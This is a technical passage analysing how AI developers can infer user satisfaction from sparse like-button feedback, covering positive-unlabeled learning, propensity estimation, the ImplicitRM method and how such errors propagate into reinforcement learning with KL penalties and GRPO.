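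But the margin covers only random sampling error. It can be trusted only if the people who answer resemble those who don't, and users who ignored the like button may well ignore a survey too. Suppose the developer had to ask 4,000 people to get the 400 answers. If satisfied users were half as likely to reply as other users, the true share of satisfied users would be 71% instead of 55%. If they were twice as likely to reply, it would be 38%. Asking more people would narrow the margin but wouldn't reduce this error.

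Even the direction of the error is hard to guess. The typed complaints in Nam and colleagues' study suggest that unhappy users would be more willing to reply, but the mostly positive ratings in the essay tool suggest the opposite.

The best remedy is probably to get replies from a larger share of a smaller sample. Of 500 people, 400 might answer if the developer pays them or requires a reply before the next question, as Chang and colleagues did with their paid workers. The possible error is then much smaller. If 220 of the 400 were satisfied, the share for all 500 would be between 44% and 64%, depending on how many of the other 100 were satisfied. The developer could also offer different payments to randomly chosen groups. If the share of satisfied users among those who reply changes little as the reply rate rises, the people who decline are probably not very different from those who reply.

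Some survey answers will be false. Bekker and Davis mention respondents who deny they smoke, and users may similarly tell a friendly assistant that they were satisfied when they weren't. If one in ten dissatisfied users did this, a result of 55% would mean that only 50% were satisfied. Indifferent users count as y = 0, so the survey should also let them say they had no strong opinion. Otherwise, some of them will choose "satisfied".

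A developer may need to check only one kind of response, because Zhu and colleagues prove that, under SCAR, the approval probability for one kind determines α. Suppose a survey finds that 84% of the users who received A responses were satisfied. Then α is 0.84 × 0.714, or 0.6. If the developer knows only that at most 90% were satisfied, the upper limit on α still falls from 0.71 to 0.64.

Zhu and colleagues suggest this approach for annotators who are experts on only part of the data. A company could apply it to coding answers, for example, because programmers can test whether the code works. Working code doesn't always satisfy the user, though. The calculation also uses the share of likes that went to A, so it will be wrong if users press the button more readily for A than for B. A survey of all silent users doesn't have this weakness.

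## Does the chance of speaking up depend on the response?

If people react more readily to some kinds of answer than to others, the correction is wrong even when a survey measures α perfectly. In the earlier split of the running example, people record 8% of their approvals of factual answers and 2% of their approvals of chat.

| | Factual answers | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 5,000 | 5,000 |
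| Satisfactory | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Likes | 240 | 60 |
| Score if silence counts as disapproval | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Score after a SCAR correction with α = 0.6 | 96% | 24% |
| True approval probability | 60% | 60% |

The SCAR correction divides both uncorrected scores by the overall label frequency of 5%, so factual answers still look four times as good as chat. To remove this false ratio, the developer needs a separate propensity e(x) for each kind of response.

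### The log fixes only the product

In the log, 4.8% of factual answers and 1.2% of chat replies get a like. Each rate is a product p(x)e(x), and many pairs of factors give the same product.

| Explanation | p, factual | p, chat | e, factual | e, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | 60% | 60% | 8% | 2% |
| Equal propensity (SCAR) | 96% | 24% | 5% | 5% |
| Chat is better | 40% | 80% | 12% | 1.5% |
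| The two factors exchanged | 8% | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| People record every approval | 4.8% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

A developer can multiply p(x) by any positive number and divide e(x) by the same number without changing the fit, as long as neither exceeds 1. Under SCAR that number has to be the same for every response, so the log determines how responses rank by p(x) even when it doesn't determine p(x) itself. Without SCAR the number can differ from one response to the next, so the log doesn't determine the ranking either. A larger log only gives a more precise estimate of p(x)e(x) for each response.

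Knowing α rules out some of these explanations, but not enough to identify the right one. The first three rows all have α = 0.6, as does any other pair of approval probabilities that averages 60%, from 20% for factual answers and 100% for chat to 100% for factual answers and 20% for chat. Bekker and Davis warned about the explanation in the last row when they introduced the SAR assumption. A model that sets every propensity to 1 and just predicts likes fits the data perfectly.

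### Weighting each like by its propensity

A developer who knows the propensities can correct for them. A like with propensity e stands for 1/e approved responses on average, of which 1/e − 1 got no like. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) therefore count each like as 1/e positive examples and 1 − 1/e negative examples. The second number is negative, so it cancels the approved responses that got no like and would otherwise count as negatives.

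In the example, each like on a factual answer counts as 12.5 positives and −11.5 negatives. The 240 likes become 3,000 positives, and the 4,760 silences minus 2,760 leave 2,000 negatives. Each like on a chat reply counts as 50 positives and −49 negatives, so the 60 likes also become 3,000 positives, and 4,940 − 2,940 again leaves 2,000 negatives. Both totals are correct. Written as a loss for one response, the rule is

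(s/e(x)) · (loss if labeled 1) + (1 − s/e(x)) · (loss if labeled 0).

If e(x) is the same for every response, averaging this over the log gives the PU formula αK₁ + U₀ − αK₀ from the earlier section.

If the developer uses a wrong value ê(x), the score approaches p(x)e(x)/ê(x) instead of p(x). For factual answers, assuming a propensity of 16% instead of 8% halves the score from 60% to 30%. Assuming 4% doubles it to 120%, which the model has to cap at 100%. If every propensity is wrong by the same factor, the order of the scores stays the same until they reach the cap, but errors that differ between kinds of response can change the order.

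The weights also make the estimate noisy. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, derived the same loss for recommender systems and calculated its variance. For one response, the variance is proportional to

p(x) · (1/e(x) − p(x)).

This is 0.24 if people record every approval, 7.1 for the factual answers and 29.6 for chat. A developer would need about 124 times as many chat replies to estimate the average loss as well as they could if people recorded every approval.

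Saito and colleagues reduce this noise by replacing any propensity below a minimum M with M. With M = 5%, each like on a chat reply counts as 20 positives instead of 50. The variance falls by about five-sixths, but the estimated approval of chat falls from 60% to 24%. This clipping brings back part of the error that the weights were meant to remove, especially for the kinds of answer that users are least likely to respond to.

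### Where the propensities can come from

Sometimes the developer knows the rule for who gets a label. Bekker and Davis give the example of a hospital with a protocol for testing patients. A company that runs a chat assistant controls only part of this process. If it shows the like button on a random tenth of answers, it knows that one factor of e(x) is 0.1, but it doesn't know how often a satisfied user who sees the button will press it.

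Another source is a restriction on which features can affect the propensity. If approval depended only on the answer's content, the propensity depended only on, say, the size of the button, and every kind of content appeared with every button size, the log would determine both factors up to one constant. The developer could then rank answers by approval and use a survey of α to set the constant.

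Bekker and colleagues make a weaker assumption, a version of SAR in which approval may depend on any of the features but the propensity depends only on a known subset of them. SCAR then holds within each group of examples that have the same values for that subset. If the conversation type alone determines the propensity, the developer can treat factual answers and chat as two separate SCAR problems.

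The developer then needs a separate way to find the level for each group. Suppose some kind of factual answer satisfies everyone. Its like rate is 8%, the propensity for factual answers, and dividing the group's average of 4.8% by 8% gives the correct 60%. Now suppose the best kind of chat reply satisfies only 80% of users. Its like rate is 1.6%, so the developer would estimate that people approve of 75% of chat replies and rank chat above factual answers. So an error that only shifts the level within one group can change the order between groups.

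Splitting the data also becomes impractical when many features affect the propensity, so Bekker and colleagues train two models together. Their method, SAR-EM, repeats two steps:

1. For each silent response, use the current models to calculate the chance that it is a hidden approval, p(x)(1 − e(x))/(1 − p(x)e(x)).
2. Retrain the approval model with these chances as partial labels, and retrain the propensity model to predict likes, weighting each response by its chance of having been approved.

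The two steps improve the fit to the likes, but many pairs of models fit equally well, so the restriction on the propensity model has to narrow the choice. In their earlier paper, Bekker and Davis also shrink the estimated propensities in every round, which favors explanations in which some responses are almost certainly positive. That preference is another assumption, and it can't be confirmed from the log.

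Bekker and colleagues tested SAR-EM on eight datasets, including newsgroup posts, medical records and images. They added artificial features that determined the propensity, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and gave the method a list of these features. SAR-EM separated positives from negatives significantly better than two SCAR methods and better than counting unlabeled examples as negative. Counting unlabeled examples as negative sometimes beat the SCAR methods, which try to classify the right number of examples as positive. If they choose the wrong examples, they produce false positives as well as false negatives.

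SAR-EM's estimated propensities had a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset. Always guessing 0.5 would also meet this threshold, with an error of at most 0.09, but many of SAR-EM's errors were close to zero. The experiment shows that the method can work when the developer knows which features affect labeling. Nobody knows this for likes, and features such as tone and topic probably affect both satisfaction and the urge to react.

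The most dependable way to estimate these propensities is to request feedback at random. Suppose the developer asks for verdicts on random samples of factual answers and chat replies, and gets 400 responses for each. If 60% are satisfied in both groups, the propensities are 4.8/60 = 8% and 1.2/60 = 2%, with sampling error giving ranges of about 7.4% to 8.7% and 1.9% to 2.2%. This assumes that the people who respond resemble those who don't. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance, so a survey by conversation type won't reveal whether people react more to cheerful answers within each type.

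Randomly changing the button is less informative. If a larger button doubles the likes on every kind of answer, the developer learns that e(x) doubled, but not whether it rose from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%.

### What a test of SCAR can detect

Before estimating propensities, a developer might want to check whether they vary at all, because allowing for variation that isn't there can make a method slower and less accurate. In *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) compared a SCAR method, which assumes a constant propensity, with a SAR method, which lets it vary. They used data where every positive had a 50% chance of a label. On a set of small photographs, the SCAR method classified 81% correctly and the SAR method 72%. The SCAR method was less accurate on two of the seven datasets but faster on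 all of them.

Their test uses the fact that, under SCAR, labeled positives look like a random sample of all positives. It takes α as known and has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict labels, with the unlabeled examples as negatives.
2. Build a stand-in for the full set of positives from the labeled examples and the unlabeled ones with the highest scores, until it contains a share α of the data.
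3. Draw random labels from this set many times, giving every member the same chance, and record how much each random sample differs from the set.
4. Reject SCAR if the real labeled examples differ from the set more than nearly all the random samples do.

Any statistic that compares two distributions can measure the difference. Teisseyre and colleagues tried four and recommend one based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the features one at a time. On seven real datasets with artificial labels, the test using it falsely rejected SCAR no more than the intended 5% of the time. The test detected the violation in 24% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset, when labeling depended moderately on one feature, and in 57% to 100% when that dependence was twice as strong.

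The running example shows a limit of the test. Given α = 0.6, the test builds a set of 6,000 positives. Factual answers have the higher predicted like rate, so the set includes all 5,000 of them and only 1,000 chat replies, which makes it 83% factual. The likes are 80% factual. Random samples of 300 from the set would often differ from it by that much, so the test would probably not reject SCAR, even though people record approvals of factual answers four times as readily as approvals of chat replies. The test can't use the true set of satisfactory responses, which is 50% factual.

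With 100 times as much data, the gap between 80% and 83% would be far too large to be due to chance, and the test would reject SCAR. But it would also reject SCAR if SCAR were true and people approved of 96% of factual answers and 24% of chat, because the log would be identical. In step 2, the test in effect assumes that the highest-scoring responses are all positive and the rest are all negative. This assumption is much less plausible for likes than for photographs of objects.

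Teisseyre and colleagues prove that the false rejection rate stays within its limit if the constructed set is exactly right. They note that their guarantee for the set may become weak when α is large and c is small. Their example adds 4 of 84 unlabeled cases to the labeled ones, while the running example would add 5,700 of 9,700.

A simpler check works even if the classes overlap. Under SCAR, no kind of response can have a like rate above c, which the developer can calculate from α. In the example, c is 5% and the highest like rate is 4.8%, so the log is consistent with SCAR. If people recorded 9% of their approvals of factual answers and 1% of their approvals of chat, factual answers would have a like rate of 5.4%, which under SCAR would mean that people approved of 108% of them. The developer could then reject SCAR, but would still not know the propensities.

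### Evidence from recommender systems

The best evidence from real users comes from recommender systems, because a few datasets pair ordinary feedback with ratings of randomly chosen items. Yahoo! R3, for example, contains users' ratings of songs they chose themselves, plus 5,400 users' ratings of ten random songs each. Researchers can train a model on the ratings of self-chosen songs and test it on the ratings of random ones.

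Saito and colleagues model a click as the product of exposure (the user saw the item) and relevance (the user was interested in it). The probability of exposure serves as the propensity. They estimate it by dividing an item's clicks by those of the most popular item and taking the square root. An item with 1% of that item's clicks gets a propensity of 0.1, so each click on it counts ten times as much as one on the most popular item.

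On Yahoo! R3, they turned ratings of four or five stars into positive feedback and hid the rest. Their method, Rel-MF, ranked the random songs 20% better than an earlier method that gives more weight to items the user probably saw. The measure rewards relevant songs near the top of a five-song list. Rel-MF also did better on rarely played songs, except when the models had to pick a single song.

The square root is a compromise between two explanations of popularity. In the running example, it sets the propensity of chat at half that of factual answers, since √(1.2/4.8) = 0.5. The estimated gap in quality then falls from 4:1 to 2:1. This makes the estimate more accurate if people are equally satisfied with both kinds, but it introduces an error if factual answers are four times as good.

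A later comparison, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning in Implicit Feedback from Data Missing-Not-At-Random Perspective* (2025), found smaller gains. It tested many methods on Yahoo! R3 and on similar datasets of coats and short videos. The table shows two measures on the randomly requested ratings. AUC is the chance that the model scores a relevant item above an irrelevant one, and the other measure rates the top five items from 0 to 1.

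| Method | Coats: AUC | Songs: AUC | Videos: AUC | Coats: top five | Songs: top five | Videos: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.604 | 0.633 | 0.810 | 0.629 | 0.710 | 0.532 |
| Same extra weight for every positive | 0.629 | 0.649 | 0.818 | 0.636 | 0.728 | 0.535 |
| Rel-MF | 0.631 | 0.666 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.714 | 0.536 |
| New two-phase method | 0.650 | 0.666 | 0.827 | 0.653 | 0.730 | 0.540 |

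Correcting for exposure helped on every dataset, but giving all positive feedback a single extra weight produced much of the same gain. On the song data, the single weight beat Rel-MF at choosing the top five. The two studies prepared the data differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

The new method first estimates which unclicked items the user saw. It draws a boundary around the clicked items with a one-class method and treats any unclicked item inside it as seen and disliked. This would be risky for a chat assistant, where the user has usually had the chance to read the answer. Among answers that got no feedback, those most similar to liked ones are probably good candidates for unspoken approval, but the method would label them as bad.

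Its second phase allows for causes that the data don't include. Suppose half of an assistant's users are in a hurry. They approve of 40% of answers and never press the like button, while the others approve of 80% and press it for 10% of the answers they approve of. Overall, users approve of 60% of answers and like 4%. Dividing the like rate by the average willingness to press the button among all users, 5%, gives an approval rate of 80%, which is too high. The correct divisor is the average among satisfied users, which is higher, at 6.7%, because they are less often in a hurry.

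The paper handles this by assuming that the odds of the true propensity differ from those of the estimate by at most a factor Γ, and training for the worst case within that range. The main experiments used a Γ of 1.1, which for an estimate of 2% allows true values from about 1.8% to 2.2%. Γ would have to be above 4 to cover an estimate that confused the propensity of chat with that of factual answers. Γ can't be determined from the log, and the paper suggests using a small unbiased dataset to set it.

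These methods can use a song's popularity because the same song reaches thousands of users, but a chat assistant may give a particular answer only once. Its developer therefore has to estimate propensities from general features of the answer, which are also the features that predict satisfaction.

### ImplicitRM

ImplicitRM (Wang et al., 2026) is an attempt to learn both factors for language model responses without outside knowledge of either. It sorts responses into four groups by whether the person was satisfied and whether they were "active", meaning that they would record their approval if they were satisfied. The last two columns show the results of the method's formulas for the running example, using the true values of p and e.

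| Group | Satisfied | Active | In the log | Share of silent factual answers | Share of silent chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | Yes | Yes | Like | 0% | 0% |
| Negative-active | No | Yes | Silence | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Positive-passive | Yes | No | Silence | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| Negative-passive | No | No | Silence | 38.7% | 39.7% |

The positive-passive group contains the hidden approvals. ImplicitRM estimates the group shares with two small neural networks, one for p and one for e. Both take their input from the same large language model, whose own parameters stay fixed. Each training step calculates the group probabilities from the current estimates p̂ and ê, then holds them constant while it moves each network toward a target. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the targets are

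for p̂: s + (1 − s) · p̂(1 − ê)/(1 − p̂ê)

for ê: s + (1 − s) · ê(1 − p̂)/(1 − p̂ê).

A liked response has a target of 1 for both. For a silent response, the target for p̂ is the estimated chance that it is a hidden approval. This is the same as in SAR-EM, except that ImplicitRM doesn't restrict the propensity to certain features.

Besides aiding stability, holding the probabilities constant helps prevent a trivial solution. Bekker and colleagues point out that a model trained to minimize the same kind of loss directly, with its own predictions as partial labels, could reach a loss of zero by predicting that everyone approves of everything.

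Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with known ratings. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses rated for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has responses to about 64,000 prompts, each response with an overall score from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues rated for the severity of possible harm. The researchers split each dataset's ratings at the median to get a yes-or-no label y, then hid the negative labels and some of the positive ones. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predicted scores explain. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0.

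| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as disapproval | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| PU formula without the clamp | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Clamped PU formula | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| SelectMix (a method for noisy labels) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although SelectMix had a smaller average absolute error on the first two. ImplicitRM also did better than counting silence as disapproval with five other language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ImplicitRM raised their R² by 0.19 to 0.28.

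R² exaggerates the practical difference because it falls when scores are too low, even if they rank the responses perfectly. Suppose half of the responses are good, people record half of their approvals, and a model trained to count silence as 0 separates good from bad without error. It gives every good response 0.5 and every bad one 0, so its R² is 0.5. If people recorded 10% of their approvals, the model would still rank the responses perfectly, but its R² would be −0.62.

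This probably explains much of how the gap changes with the amount of feedback. Wang and colleagues varied the share of approvals recorded, the label frequency c (α in their notation). On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over counting silence as disapproval shrank from about 0.65 at c = 0.1 to 0.10 at c = 0.9. The gap would shrink in a similar way even if the two methods ranked responses equally well.

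The reinforcement learning results are better evidence that the ranking improved, because the overall level of the scores matters little in GRPO. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train two small Qwen models, with rewards from reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Another language model then judged whether the Qwen models' answers to harmful requests were safe.

| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
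|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, silence as disapproval | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SelectMix | 90.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, silence as disapproval | 90.8% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, SelectMix | 95.8% | 95.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, ImplicitRM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 89.7% |

ImplicitRM led on every benchmark. But the judge counted any refusal as safe, and the comparison didn't measure whether the models also began refusing harmless requests.

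Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. One reduced version got R² values of 0.24, 0.45 and 0.68 on the three datasets, and the other got 0.22, 0.39 and 0.65. According to the paper's text, the first version assumes there are no hidden approvals and the second freezes the propensity network, but the labels in the results table imply the reverse. Neither reading fits the formulas easily. If there are no hidden approvals, the target for p̂ is s, so that version should match the model that counts silence as disapproval, yet both versions scored well above that model. The ablations therefore don't show clearly which part of the method produces the gain.

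### Why the unbiasedness theorem doesn't settle the matter

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss for p̂ is an unbiased estimate of the loss under the true labels, provided that the group probabilities are correct. This follows because averaging the true chance of approval over likes and silences gives p(x). But the correct group probabilities depend on p(x) and e(x), which the method is trying to learn. The theorem shows that training won't move away from a correct answer.

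Wrong estimates can be just as stable. In the SCAR explanation of the running example, p̂ = 0.96 and ê = 0.05 for factual answers. With these values, the formula gives a 95.8% chance that silence after a factual answer hides approval, while the true chance is 58%. The average target for p̂ is 0.048 + 0.952 × 0.958 = 0.96, so the next update changes nothing. Every pair of p̂ and ê whose product matches the like rate is stable in the same way.

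Exchanging p̂ and ê in the equations also turns one target into the other, so the names "preference" and "propensity" have no effect on training. With unlimited data, and with p̂ and ê set freely for each kind of response, the result depends on where training starts. The table shows the values that repeated full updates reach.

| Starting p̂ and ê | Final p̂ and ê, factual | Final p̂ and ê, chat |
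|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.22 and 0.22 | 0.11 and 0.11 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.59 and 0.08 | 0.565 and 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.08 and 0.59 | 0.02 and 0.565 |
| True values | 0.60 and 0.08 | 0.60 and 0.02 |

With equal starting values, the fit divides the difference between factual answers and chat evenly between the two factors, much as Saito and colleagues' square root does. The second row comes close to the truth only because it starts close to it. The third row gives the same fit with the two factors swapped.

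Real networks have less freedom, since they give similar responses similar scores, and this can favor some explanations over others. For example, if many good responses have like rates that level off at the same value, the networks can fit this naturally with p̂ at 1 and ê constant. The fit with p̂ and ê exchanged is equally natural, because the two networks have the same design and input. The method recovered p well in the experiments, so something in the training must have favored the right solution there. We can't tell from the equations what it was, and a developer with real likes would have no true labels to check whether it had worked again.

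### How far simulated silence resembles real silence

The simulated data also lack the problem that motivates the method. According to the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues initially made every satisfied user active, then masked approvals at random to reach the desired label frequency. This satisfies SCAR, since every approved response had the same chance of keeping its label, whatever its type.

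The paper attributes the weaker results of standard PU methods to their assumption of a uniform labeling probability, but that assumption held in these data. ImplicitRM may instead have done better because it trains more stably or estimates the label frequency better. The results support it as a PU method under SCAR, but they don't show whether it can correct for users who react more often to some kinds of answer than to others.

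The method is likely to work least well on real feedback about safety, the area where the paper tests reinforcement learning. In the PKU-SafeRLHF simulation, a safe refusal is as likely to keep its positive label as any other safe answer, but Meta's users rarely sent a heart after a refusal. A model trained on such reactions could fit the shortage of hearts on refusals with low approval, low propensity or any mixture of the two.

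A harder simulation could assign different propensities to factual answers and chat, or make users less likely to react to refusals, and check whether ImplicitRM recovers the difference. A test on real users would need likes from ordinary use of an assistant for training and ratings of randomly chosen answers for evaluation, as Yahoo! R3 provides for songs. The developer could also use those ratings to estimate the propensities directly, at least for broad kinds of answer.

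## How mistakes about silence carry into reinforcement learning

Some of a reward model's errors may have no effect on reinforcement learning, while training can greatly magnify others. The policy only chooses among possible answers to the same prompt, so an error matters if it changes how those answers compare.

### From a reward to a policy

Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). For a given prompt, the best possible policy is

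π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all possible outputs. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same exponential form for a single training step in *Rate or Fate?*, with the current policy in place of π₀. Real training moves toward π* but may stop well short of it.

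For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z cancels:

π*(B)/π*(A) = π₀(B)/π₀(A) · exp((r(B) − r(A))/β).

Adding the same amount to both rewards therefore changes nothing. But an error in the difference between them appears in the exponent, where a small β makes it larger.

### The same propensity for every response

Under SCAR, a reward model trained with silence as 0 learns r(x) = c · p(x). The exponent is then c · p(x)/β, or p(x)/(β/c), so the policy is the same as if the reward were true approval and the penalty were β/c. At c = 0.05, a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 2 with true approval.

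Suppose one answer satisfies 80% of users and another satisfies 60%, and the starting model gives each half of the time. With true approval as the reward and β = 0.1, training would raise the better answer's share to 88%. With likes as the reward, its share would rise only to 52.5%. The developer can undo this by lowering β to 0.005. This doesn't require knowing c, since developers usually choose β by trial.

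The level of the like score matters more when the developer adds the score to other rewards. If a redesigned button doubles the number of likes, the retrained score will count twice as much relative to the safety reward, even though users are no more satisfied.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this cancels any linear change to the rewards. So if the like score is the only reward, a SCAR correction that multiplies every score by 1/c has no effect on GRPO.

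### A propensity that varies by prompt

If the propensity depends only on the prompt u, likes still favor the better answer, as shown earlier, but the effective penalty is β/e(u). With β = 0.02 and the earlier propensities of 8% for factual answers and 2% for chat, the effective penalty is 0.25 on factual prompts and 1 on chat prompts. If a good answer (80% approval) and a poor one (40%) start out equally likely, the good one ends up with 83% of the probability on a factual prompt and 60% on a chat prompt.

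The logarithmic reward described earlier, ln P(s=1|x), removes this difference, as does GRPO's division by the standard deviation. But if all the answers to a prompt are equally good, their scores differ only by the reward model's errors, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes those errors as large as real differences between answers to other prompts.

### A propensity that varies by answer

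Training can favor the wrong answer if the propensity differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose answer A satisfies 80% of users, of whom 2% press the like button, and answer B satisfies 60%, of whom 5% press it. The like rates are 1.6% for A and 3% for B. With ln P(s=1|x) as the reward and equal starting probabilities, the odds of B against A become

(0.03/0.016)^(1/β) = 1.875^(1/β).

With the logarithm of true approval as the reward, they would be (0.6/0.8)^(1/β) = 0.75^(1/β).

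| | Share of B, true approval as reward | Share of B, likes as reward | Users satisfied, true approval as reward | Users satisfied, likes as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| β = 1 | 43% | 65% | 71% | 67% |
| β = 0.25 | 24% | 93% | 75% | 61% |

The like rate rises from 2.3% before training to 2.9% at β = 0.25, so the developer's own figures would show an improvement.

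No value of β fixes this. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, which limits the gain from good rewards as well as the harm from bad ones, while a small β moves it further toward B. B has the higher like rate because its advantage in propensity (2.5 to 1) exceeds A's advantage in approval (1.33 to 1). A SCAR correction multiplies both like rates by the same number, so B stays ahead. A developer who lowers β to compensate for rare likes will also strengthen any preference for answers that attract likes without being better.

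### Scoring silence as zero or as a penalty

A developer could also skip the reward model and train directly on the likes that fresh outputs receive. Whether a response met with silence then scores 0 or a negative number makes little difference on average.

The simplest policy gradient method samples an output x from the current policy, observes s and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

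(s − b) ∇ ln π(x).

The baseline b is a number the developer subtracts from every score for that prompt. Its average contribution is −b times

Σ π(x) ∇ ln π(x) = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities always add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same for every b. With b = 0, silent responses contribute nothing and the policy learns from approvals alone. With b = 0.5, a like counts as +0.5 and silence as −0.5, which looks like treating silence as disapproval. In this setting the two positions are the same method in expectation.

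When answers A and B are equally probable, scoring silence −0.5 and likes +0.5 makes the variance of a single update about 11 times as large as scoring them 0 and 1. Because likes are rare, setting the baseline b to the average like rate of 2.3% reduces the variance by only about 2% compared with b = 0. If the true verdicts were observed, the average would be 70%, and subtracting it would cut the variance by about 70%.

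GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward. If a like counts as 1 and silence as 0, one like in a group of 16 makes the average 0.0625, so the liked answer scores +0.94 and each silent one −0.06. (Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into 3.9 and −0.26.) An answer that pleases its reader but gets no like is pushed down slightly, but on the rare occasions it gets a like, the push up is 15 times as large. Over many samples, the answer gains if its like rate is above the average for the prompt. Hidden approvals therefore do no lasting harm unless readers are less likely to click like on some answers they approve of than on others.

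This argument holds only if the outputs come from the current policy and every silent answer to a prompt gets the same score. In an old log, the average of ∇ ln π(x) is no longer zero once the policy has changed, so a penalty for silence lowers the probability of outputs the old policy often produced. A method that estimates a different chance of approval for each silence also changes the expected direction of the update.

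### What rare approvals cost

Even when likes point in the right direction on average, they give a weak signal. To tell an answer with 80% satisfaction from one with 60%, a developer with true verdicts needs about 40 samples of each for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. If people record only 5% of their approvals, the developer has to distinguish like rates of 4% and 3%. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to

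(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97)/0.01² = 675,

compared with (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.2² = 10 for true verdicts. That is about 68 times as many, or 2,700 of each.

Group methods such as GRPO waste much of this data. At a like rate of 3%, all 16 answers in a group get no likes with probability 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. Their scores are then identical, so the group provides no training signal. Collecting such groups would also require showing users 16 answers to the same prompt, when they normally see one.

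A reward model avoids silent groups because it gives every answer a score, based on likes for similar answers to other prompts. But it also makes random errors permanent, so the policy can exploit them for as long as training lasts, whereas errors in fresh likes would average out. Suppose a log contains 200 examples of each of many kinds of answer, all with a true like rate of 3%. By chance, about one kind in twelve will get 10 or more likes rather than the expected 6. A reward model that fits these counts will overrate that kind by two-thirds or more, and with a logarithmic reward and β = 0.25, the policy will multiply that kind's odds by at least 7.7. A real reward model smooths over similar answers, which reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

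### Training against verifiers that reject correct answers

The closest controlled experiments come from mathematics and programming, where developers train models against a verifier, usually a program that compares an answer with a reference or runs code on tests. Rejecting a correct answer is the same error as counting unspoken approval as disapproval.

Rad and colleagues describe a verifier by

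J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate).

If nobody likes an answer they disapprove of, the false positive rate for likes is zero, the false negative rate is 1 − c, and J is c. In their model of GRPO without a KL penalty, correct answers eventually take over whenever J is above zero, so noise affects only the speed of learning. The delay can still be severe. Late in training, the share of wrong answers at training time t is proportional to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but to 1/t if there are some.

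*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports coding experiments by Rad and colleagues in which a model trained with a clean verifier scored 20.8. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap between clean and noisy rewards, using small Qwen models on school math problems. Accuracy with noisy rewards stayed lower even after a large increase in the number of answers sampled per problem.

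A KL penalty changes the theoretical result too. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed β, noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse final policy, no matter how long training lasts. This is again the effect of a constant c, because noise weakens the reward but leaves the penalty at full strength.

Their correction subtracts the false positive rate from each reward and divides by J. They tested it with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after training with randomly flipped rewards.

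| Model | False positives / false negatives | J | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction always helped, but at J = 0.1 it recovered only part of the lost performance. In this version of GRPO, subtracting the group average already removes the false positive rate, so the correction in effect multiplies the rewards by 1/J, which changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as lowering β. The Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularizing effect. Alternatively, the original β may have been too high for that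 model, or the step size too small.

The most relevant test used a real reward model that wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 39% of correct ones. Nearly all its errors therefore came from rejecting correct answers, a one-sidedness it shares with a like button. Correcting for these errors raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% and the Qwen model's from 70.9% to 73.2%.

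### Rechecking the rejected answers

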